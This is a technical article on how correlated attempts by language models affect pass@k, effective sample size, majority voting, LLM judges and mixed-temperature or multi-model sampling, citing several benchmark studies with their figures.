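| Benchmark | Model | Pass@1 | ρ (95% interval) | Retry succeeds after one failure | Coverage with 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.47 (0.40–0.54) | 41% | 1.00 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.41 (0.24–0.54) | 55% | 1.00 |
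| MATH | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.27 | 0.48 (0.41–0.55) | 14% | 0.98 |
| MATH | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.61 (0.54–0.66) | 19% | 0.98 |

All four rows are for instruction-tuned models, and the analysis has no base models for comparison, so these values of ρ can't show whether tuning raised it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a ρ of 0.49 on MATH-500 before any RLVR, which is in the same range.

Bay and Yearick also tested whether attempts at a single problem are independent. They used another public log, in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered each of the 500 MATH-500 problems 256 times in each of five sessions. If something about a session affected all its attempts, a problem's success rate would vary between sessions more than chance would explain. After allowing for chance, they estimated a within-problem correlation of 0.0007, compared with 0.402 from differences between problems. Almost all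 of the correlation comes from some problems being harder for the model than others.

The shape of a pass@k curve is not enough to identify the source of the correlation. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) fits the curves from Brown and colleagues in two ways. The first assumes that problems differ in difficulty and attempts are independent. The second assumes that attempts depend on one another, so that k attempts count as a smaller number of independent ones. Both fit the curves well for large k. The five-session log supports the difficulty explanation, at least for one small model at one temperature.

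Tool-using agents may behave differently. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, report that repeated evaluations often vary more than independent draws would, especially for agents. They found strong evidence of extra variation on AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, an agent benchmark. In their baseline model, success depends only on a system's overall ability and a task's difficulty, so some of the extra variation may come from systems being unusually good or bad at particular tasks, which is compatible with independent attempts. But two runs of an agent can also share a broken website or files left over from an earlier run, in which case even attempts at the same task are not independent.

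### The effective number of samples

Correlated samples also give less information about a model's average accuracy. With n attempts at one randomly drawn problem, the number of correct answers has a variance of

n · s(1 − s) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, which survey statisticians use when they interview several people from the same household. Dividing n by it gives the effective number of samples:

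n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective sample size is the number of attempts, each at a different randomly drawn problem, that would estimate average accuracy equally well. As n grows, it rises toward 1/ρ but never exceeds that limit. With ρ = 0.47, two attempts at a problem give 1.36 effective samples, ten give 1.91, and 10,000 give 2.13.

A researcher who wants to estimate accuracy on competition mathematics in general should therefore add problems rather than samples. Bay and Yearick calculate that if ρ is about 0.5, treating 256 samples per problem as independent makes a confidence interval about eleven times too narrow. If the researcher only wants the model's accuracy on a fixed set of problems, more samples always make the estimate more precise.

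A user can still benefit from making more than two attempts. The 8B Llama model's first two samples solve about 37% of the MATH problems, and 10,000 samples solve 98%. Bay and Yearick likewise point out that more attempts eventually barely improve an estimate of accuracy, but can keep finding solutions as long as a checker can recognize them.

### Why ρ says little about the hundredth attempt

ρ depends only on the average and the variance of θ, and these determine pass@1 and pass@2 completely. Later attempts depend on more than that. A common way to model the full spread of θ is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and can take many shapes, including one with peaks near both 0 and 1. If θ follows a beta distribution, the number of correct answers in a fixed number of attempts follows a *beta-binomial* distribution, with

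s = α / (α + β)

ρ = 1 / (α + β + 1)

Each failure adds 1 to β and leaves α unchanged, so the probability that the next attempt succeeds after k failures is

α / (α + β + k) = s(1 − ρ) / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

At k = 1, this formula reduces to the earlier result, (1 − ρ)s, which holds for any distribution. For larger k, it holds only if the beta distribution fits. In the invented example, the tuned model's chance of success after two failures is 1.3%, but a beta distribution with the same s and ρ gives 6.6%. By 256 attempts, coverage would be 81% under the beta distribution, but it stays at 60% in the example. They differ despite having the same pass@1, pass@2 and ρ because the beta distribution gives many hard problems a small positive θ, while all the hard problems in the example have a θ of exactly zero.

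Most problems still unsolved after k attempts have a success probability per attempt, θ, below roughly 1/k. After a hundred failures, θ is probably below 1%, and whether another hundred attempts are likely to help depends on how many such problems have θ near 0.005 and how many have it near 0.00001.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, work out what this implies for the whole curve. On any single problem, the chance that k attempts all fail shrinks exponentially, as (1 − θ)^k. But averaged over problems, the failure rate often shrinks much more slowly, as a *power law*, k^(−b). They prove that, under mild conditions, the failure rate follows this power law for large k if and only if the density of θ near zero is proportional to θ^(b − 1). The smaller b is, the more problems have θ very close to zero. For a beta distribution,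 b equals α.

Under a power law, each doubling of the number of attempts solves the same share of the remaining problems, 1 − 2^(−b). The MATH-500 scores from Chen and colleagues follow this pattern closely. The table gives the percentage of problems still unsolved.

| Attempts | Base model | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.8 | 13.4 |
| 16 | 9.2 | 11.7 |
| 32 | 7.4 | 10.3 |
| 64 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 128 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
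| 256 | 3.8 | 7.0 |

Each time the number of attempts doubles, the base model solves 19% to 22% of its remaining problems and the GRPO model solves 11% to 13%, so b is about 0.33 for the base model and 0.19 for the GRPO model. After k failures, the next attempt has roughly a b/k chance of succeeding. After a hundred failures, that is about 1 in 300 for the base model and 1 in 530 for the GRPO model.

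The regularity is weaker evidence than it looks. Kazdan and colleagues point out that estimates of pass@k for different k are not independent when they come from the same samples, so the five doublings are not five separate confirmations. The counts are also small at 256 attempts, where the base model has only about 19 unsolved problems and the GRPO model about 35.

ρ alone would have predicted these results badly. A beta distribution that matches the base model's pass@1 and pass@2 predicts a coverage of about 99% with 256 samples, and the actual figure is 96.2%. For the GRPO model, it predicts about 95%, and the actual figure is 93.0%. The predictions for four attempts, by contrast, are within a percentage point for both models.

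Kazdan and colleagues fit the beta-binomial model's α and β to the number of successes on every problem, not just to pass@1 and pass@2. With 10,000 samples in total, their forecasts came closer than those of earlier methods to the pass@k values measured with 10,000 samples *per problem*. A forecast for the hundredth attempt should be based on success counts for each problem.

The failure rate does not always follow a power law, either. Schaeffer and colleagues repeatedly tried to get models to answer 159 harmful prompts. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered every prompt at least once within the sampling budget. No group of prompts had a per-attempt success rate near zero, so the failure rate fell faster than any power law as attempts increased.

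### Whether a higher ρ means that tuning did harm

ρ can rise without any loss. Suppose a model has θ = 0.5 on half of the problems and θ = 0.1 on the other half, and that training raises 0.5 to 1 and leaves 0.1 unchanged. Pass@1 rises from 0.30 to 0.55, and no problem becomes harder. But ρ rises from 0.19 to 0.82, and the chance that a retry succeeds after a failure drops from 24% to 10%. The retry does worse only because the model no longer fails on the easier problems, so those that remain after a failure are all hard.

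The same selection accounts for part of the change in the real models. On MATH-500, the chance that 255 further attempts all fail after a first failure rises from 11% to 31% with GRPO. If the GRPO model had kept the base model's coverage, its higher accuracy would have raised that chance to 17%. The rest of the increase comes from the GRPO model failing to solve more problems in 256 attempts than the base model does.

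Comparing models with nearly equal accuracy largely avoids this difficulty. The checkpoints at epochs 5 and 20 differ by less than half a point in pass@1, so the increase from 40% to 47% is almost entirely due to lower coverage. On MATH-500, BBG and REINFORCE have a pass@1 of 75.6% and 75.5%, but ρ is 0.67 for BBG and 0.77 for REINFORCE, and a retry succeeds 25% of the time with BBG and 17% with REINFORCE. Even on cautious assumptions, the difference in their pass@2 gains is nearly three standard errors, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain it. But each method had only one training run, and another run might give a different value. These comparisons suggest that the training method affects how correlated retries are, beyond its effect on accuracy.

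ρ also depends on the set of problems. If half the problems came from MATH-500 and half from AIME 2025, the base model's ρ would be 0.66 and the GRPO model's 0.83, higher than on either benchmark alone, because mixing easy and hard problems increases the variance of θ. A value from one benchmark therefore cannot be carried over to another. For the same reason, a user who already knows that a problem is hard for the model learns less from a failure than someone who picked the problem blindly.

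### When correlated attempts are acceptable or useful

A tuned model can still be the better choice for a few attempts, even though its retries are less useful. Before the first attempt, the relevant measure is the chance that *all* the planned attempts fail. On MATH-500, two attempts both fail on 23.8% of problems with the base model and 18.3% with the GRPO model. With four attempts, the figures are 16.2% and 15.4%, so the GRPO model's lead on the first attempt still outweighs its weaker retries. With eight, the base model fails less often, 11.8% against 13.4%.

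For some purposes, correlation is an advantage. A company that runs the same task every night needs the model to be right each time, and the probability that two attempts are both correct is

s² + ρ · s(1 − s)

The correlation ρ that makes retries less useful also makes repeated success more likely. The GRPO model gets a MATH-500 problem right twice in a row 73% of the time, compared with 53% for the base model. Independent attempts with the GRPO model's average accuracy would both be right only 60% of the time. In the invented example, the tuned model succeeds three times in a row with probability 0.44, whereas independence would give 0.16. The tuned model is highly reliable on 60 problems and useless on 40, which works well for a user who can find out in advance which problems are which.

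ρ describes whether attempts are right or wrong together, but it doesn't show whether the wrong ones give the same answer, which is what matters for voting.

### Retries that use the failed attempt

All these calculations assume fresh samples. A model that is shown its failed answer or an error message receives a different prompt on each attempt, so its chance of success is no longer the original θ.

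Feedback could help a narrowed model more than a varied one. If the tuned model keeps using a method that fails, an error message may get it to try another, while fresh samples would keep repeating the same one. Feedback could also hurt if the model sees its earlier answer and sticks with it. A pass@k table from fresh samples doesn't measure either effect. Estimating the value of retries with feedback requires running them and recording how often the second attempt succeeds after the first has failed.

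## Majority votes, and changing the temperature, prompt or model between attempts

A user who can't check answers has to pick one of the samples, usually by a majority vote, which selects the most common final answer. Voting works well when the model's wrong answers are scattered, but badly when it keeps making the same mistake. Changing the temperature, prompt or model between attempts may vary the mistakes, but it doesn't always make the attempts more accurate.

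### The limit of a vote

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem in 40% of its samples and the same wrong answer in the other 60%.

| Samples | At least one is right | The vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 11 | 99.6% | 25% |
| 101 | practically 100% | 2% |

If the wrong samples were instead spread evenly over six answers, each would make up only 10% of all samples, and the right answer would almost certainly win a vote among 101 samples.

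As the number of samples grows, the majority vote settles on the model's most common answer to each problem. Bay and Yearick point out that the vote's accuracy on a benchmark therefore approaches the share of problems on which the most common answer is right, a limit they call the *modal ceiling*. More samples cannot raise this limit, and they make the vote less accurate on problems where the most common answer is wrong.

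This limit was low in the log where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered each MATH-500 problem 256 times. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. The 256 samples included a right answer for 88% of the problems, but the majority vote was right for only 45%. Voting over 64 samples was nearly as accurate. For 43% of the problems, the model produced the right answer at least once but a different answer won the vote.

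Voting still scored about 18 points higher than a single sample. The right answer made up more than half of the samples on only 20% of the problems, so voting mostly succeeded on problems where the model was usually wrong but its errors were spread across many different answers.

The gap between majority-vote accuracy and coverage is smaller for stronger models. On GSM8K, voting raised accuracy from 77% to 87% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 93% to 97% for the 70B version, while coverage was nearly 100% for both.

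### Voting before and after reinforcement learning

All of those models were instruction-tuned, so their results can't show whether tuning changes the limit. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared the base model Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they trained from it with GRPO. Each model answered each of 120 AIME problems 16 times. The vote figures below are averages of the paper's four yearly results.

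| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| One sample is right | 10.0% | 19.3% |
| The vote of 16 is right | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| At least one of 16 is right | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Different final answers among 16 | 9.4 | 8.0 |

The tuned model's answers were less varied than the base model's, but its majority vote was right on 31 problems, compared with 20 for the base model. Voting added six to seven points for both models. With 256 samples, the tuned model no longer led in coverage (61.4% against the base model's 61.6%), but right answers that appear only rarely don't change a majority vote.

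If training had only made each problem's most common answer more common, majority-vote accuracy with unlimited samples would have stayed the same. The nine-point gain suggests that training also changed which answer was most common on some problems. But when a model's answers are scattered, a vote over 16 samples often misses its most common answer, so some of the gain may come from the tuned model's vote being less noisy.

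### Ten judgements of the same answer

Developers also use language models as judges, often asking for several verdicts on the same item and taking the majority. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, whether a candidate answer agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged 150 items from the VerifyBench benchmark ten times under each of three prompts, at a temperature of 0.7. One of the prompts withheld the reference answer, so the judge had to solve the problem itself.

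Zhang and Martinez calculated the correlation ρ separately for correct and incorrect candidate answers, so that the difference between the two groups would not inflate it. The values ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Qwen3-1.7B was the least correlated judge under the standard prompt, and even for it, going from ten judgements to twenty would raise the effective number only from 1.81 to 1.89. The correlation had no apparent relation to model size.

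A simulation in the same paper shows how this affects a majority vote. The simulated judge accepts 15% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones.

| ρ | Accuracy of one judgement | Accuracy of a majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.3% | 99.6% |
| 0.25 | 86.5% | 92.7% |
| 0.50 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 0.75 | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| 0.90 | 86.5% | 86.5% |

At the correlations measured on VerifyBench, ten judgements would improve on one by about two points at most.

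### What agreement among samples shows

If many samples agree, the model would probably give the same answer again. Whether the answer is likely to be right depends on how the model behaves when it is wrong.

In the invented example with the crossing curves, the tuned model has θ = 0.9 on 60 problems and θ = 0 on the other 40. If it always gives the same wrong answer to each of those 40, three samples will all agree on about 84 of the 100 problems, and 48% of those shared answers will be wrong. If its errors on each of the 40 are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, all three samples will agree on about 44 problems, and about 1% of the shared answers will be wrong. The pass@k curve and ρ are the same in both cases.

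Zhang and Martinez's results show that agreement among a judge's repeated verdicts can be misleading. They fitted a standard statistical model that estimates a judge's error rates from the pattern of its verdicts. The model assumes that repeated verdicts are independent once the true answer is known, so ten identical verdicts lead to a low estimated error rate. In all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and item set, including those with a harder set of items, the statistical model underestimated the judge's total error rate (false acceptance rate plus false rejection rate), by a median of 0.31.

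Their *beta-binomial* version, which allows for correlation, reduced the problem. But no analysis of the verdicts alone can detect a judge that accepts incorrect answers more often than correct ones, because swapping the labels "correct" and "incorrect" leaves the pattern of agreement unchanged. In seven of the 42 combinations, all on the harder items without a reference answer, the judge was no better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Detecting this requires some items with known labels.

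Agreement between samples can still help decide when to stop sampling. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) sampled at several temperatures and stopped once at least 80% of the samples at each temperature gave the same answer and all temperatures agreed on it. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, this method used 54% less computation and solved as many problems. For Qwen3-1.7B on Hi-ToM, a test of reasoning about what other people believe, coverage fell from 55% to 42%. The samples probably agreed on wrong answers to some of these questions. The method also skips the lowest temperatures, which may explain part of the drop, and some of the lost successes may have been lucky guesses.

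Agreement is even weaker evidence when the models have seen each other's answers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 15 instruction-tuned models on 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up or calculate exactly. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1. When five copies of a model saw each other's estimates and revised them twice, the typical spread among the estimates fell by 93%, but the variance of the error that all copies shared on a question fell by less than 1%. The group's error was only 2.1% lower than a single copy's, although the group required fifteen times as much generation.

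Neither of these studies compares tuned models with base models, so they show that tuned models repeat their errors, but not how much tuning contributes to this.

### Higher or mixed temperatures

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured how temperature affects accuracy and shared error by sampling teams of ten answers from each of four models. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 increased the spread within a team from 0.10 to 0.44 orders of magnitude. The variance of the shared error fell by only 4%, while the variance of the individual answers around it rose by a similar amount. The average error of a team's combined estimate hardly changed, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 0.024 to an increase of 0.013 orders of magnitude.

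In mathematics, a higher temperature can turn a correct solution into a wrong one. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) took correct solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and replaced the most likely token at places where the model writes a number. In one shopping problem, the most likely continuation prices a pair of cleats at $20 and leads to the correct total of 115. If the model samples 30 instead, it then calculates 30 − 20 = 10 and reaches 105.

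Troshin and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognize such places from the model's internal states. The model then uses the most likely token there and samples normally elsewhere. At higher temperatures, this gave a better balance between accuracy and variety than an ordinary sampling method. But they measured variety in the wording of correct solutions, which doesn't show whether attempts fail on the same problems.

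Dang et al. and Yue et al. had already found that raising the temperature of tuned models did not restore the lost coverage. Zhang et al. found the same for their tuned model. Of the three temperatures they tried, 0.6 gave the highest pass@256.

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe spread the attempts over temperatures from 0 to 1.2. They tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, this gave 7.3 points higher coverage than 1,024 samples at a temperature of 0.6. They call these base models, but the 4B model has an optional "thinking" mode, which suggests that it had already gone through post-training. Its single-attempt accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature they show.

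Sampling at mixed temperatures also used about twelve times as many samples. A fairer test gave Qwen3-4B 13,312 samples per AIME 2025 problem at a single temperature. After gpt-5 rejected answers with invalid reasoning, Qwen3-4B had solved no more problems with all 13,312 samples than with the first 1,024. It solved two more of the 30 problems when the samples were spread over several temperatures.

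This is some evidence for mixing temperatures, but the differences between them may be partly due to chance. The paper's main example is a problem that the model solved twice in 1,024 samples at temperature 0.7 and never at 0.9. If θ were 0.002 at both temperatures, there would still be about a 13% chance of no successes in 1,024 samples.

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe also compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning. At a single temperature, Polaris stayed ahead. With mixed temperatures, Qwen3-4B caught up, and both models solved 27 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. But Qwen3-4B had 128 samples at each of 14 temperatures, plus one sample at temperature zero, while Polaris had only 128 in total.

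### Different prompts

Changing the prompt could make a model try another method, which a higher temperature may not do. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this with a team of five different models. In one condition, each model received its own template for breaking a question into parts. The team's error was 4.6% lower than with a shared prompt, and the variance of the shared error was 10% lower. The improvement was significant before correction for the experiment's six prompt comparisons (p = 0.022) but not after (p = 0.089). The team already combined five models, so the result doesn't show how much different prompts would help repeated attempts by one model.

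Another change was to have the models list the factors in a calculation and have a program multiply them. This raised the team's error by 0.54 orders of magnitude and increased the share of estimates off by more than a factor of 100 from 51.5% to 66.9%. The models often chose the wrong factors, which exact multiplication could not correct.

Even the first word of an answer can affect both accuracy and coverage. Zhang and colleagues' tuned model usually begins with "Alright". When they made the base model begin with this word, its pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 13.2% and its pass@16 from 30% to 35%. Forcing other words hurt performance, and a rule that inserted "Wait" after certain formulas reduced pass@1 to 4.5% and pass@16 to 20.8%. Each rule applied to all 16 attempts, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the wording changes between attempts.

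### Several different answers in one response

A user could also ask for several different answers at once, so that the model cannot just repeat its most likely answer. Suppose it gives one wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer 25% and another wrong answer 15%. Two independent samples would include the right answer with probability 0.44. If the model instead chose a second, different answer in proportion to the remaining probabilities, the probability would rise to 0.67.

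The calculation assumes that asking for a list doesn't change the quality of the answers. But a model may misread the problem once and base the whole list on the mistake, or pad the list with implausible answers. None of the studies above compared asking for a list with drawing the same number of separate samples. The closest evidence is the calculation by Dang and colleagues for a model's most probable different answers, but it shows what a perfect list could achieve rather than what a model would write when prompted.

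A list is also less useful without a checker. Each answer appears only once, so there is no most common answer to choose.

### A different model

Switching models reduces the dependence between attempts more clearly than raising the temperature does. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, the errors of two estimates of the same quantity had a correlation of 0.906 when the estimates came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. If all estimates are equally accurate and have no overall bias, averaging two from the same model reduces the error variance by about 5%, while averaging one from each of two models reduces it by about 20%. Thirty estimates are equivalent to about 1.10 independent ones if every pair has a correlation of 0.906, and to about 1.65 if every pair has a correlation of 0.591.

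Accuracy improved less than might be expected from these figures. A team of five models with similar accuracy had an error 6.6% lower than the average for teams that each used copies of just one of the five. Its advantage over a team of copies of the best of the five was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 4,928 mixtures drawn from all 15 models significantly outperformed a team of copies of the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. Fortuna and Bertalanič also found that errors were not clearly more similar between models of the same family than between models of different families.

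Results are similar for classification. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes held as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%. If the models had erred independently, given the difficulty of each item, the majority would have been right on about 94%.

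The formula for the value of a retry also applies approximately here. The judges averaged about 68% accuracy. With a correlation of 0.39, a second judge is right on about 41% of the items that the first gets wrong, compared with 68% if their errors were independent. Trying a different model after a failure therefore helps, but less than its accuracy alone would suggest.

Changing the prompt for all nine judges together made little difference. With a reworded prompt, the effective number of votes was 2.17 and accuracy was 72.5%. When the judges reasoned step by step, both fell, to 1.94 votes and 69.2%.

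Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. Agreement was still informative, because the majority was right on only 63.1% of items when at least one judge disagreed. Some of the "errors" may be defensible readings, because the correct label was the majority opinion of 100 people and the sample was deliberately chosen to include many items on which people disagreed. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli found that the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. Like the Fermi study, this one included no base models, so it doesn't show whether tuning makes different models more alike.

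A tuned model can also be paired with its own base model, and Zhang and colleagues compared this mix with the tuned model alone. They drew each attempt from the tuned Qwen3-4B with probability 0.92 and from its base model otherwise. The mix's pass@1 was 19.0%. Its pass@256 was 61.45%, compared with 61.40% for the tuned model alone, so including about 20 base-model answers among the 256 barely changed coverage. A larger share might improve coverage, but it would lower single-attempt accuracy.

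Combining the models *within* each answer worked better. At every token, Zhang and colleagues compared the two models' most likely choices. They used the tuned model's token where the choices differed, at about 4% of positions, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. Pass@1 stayed at 19.0%, while pass@256 rose to 67.5%, which was 6.1 points above the tuned model (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). The lead over the base model was almost as large, but its interval just included zero. The answers were also more varied than the tuned model's, with 8.8 different final answers among 16 instead of 8.0. Both models have to run for every token, so the same number of attempts takes considerably more computation.
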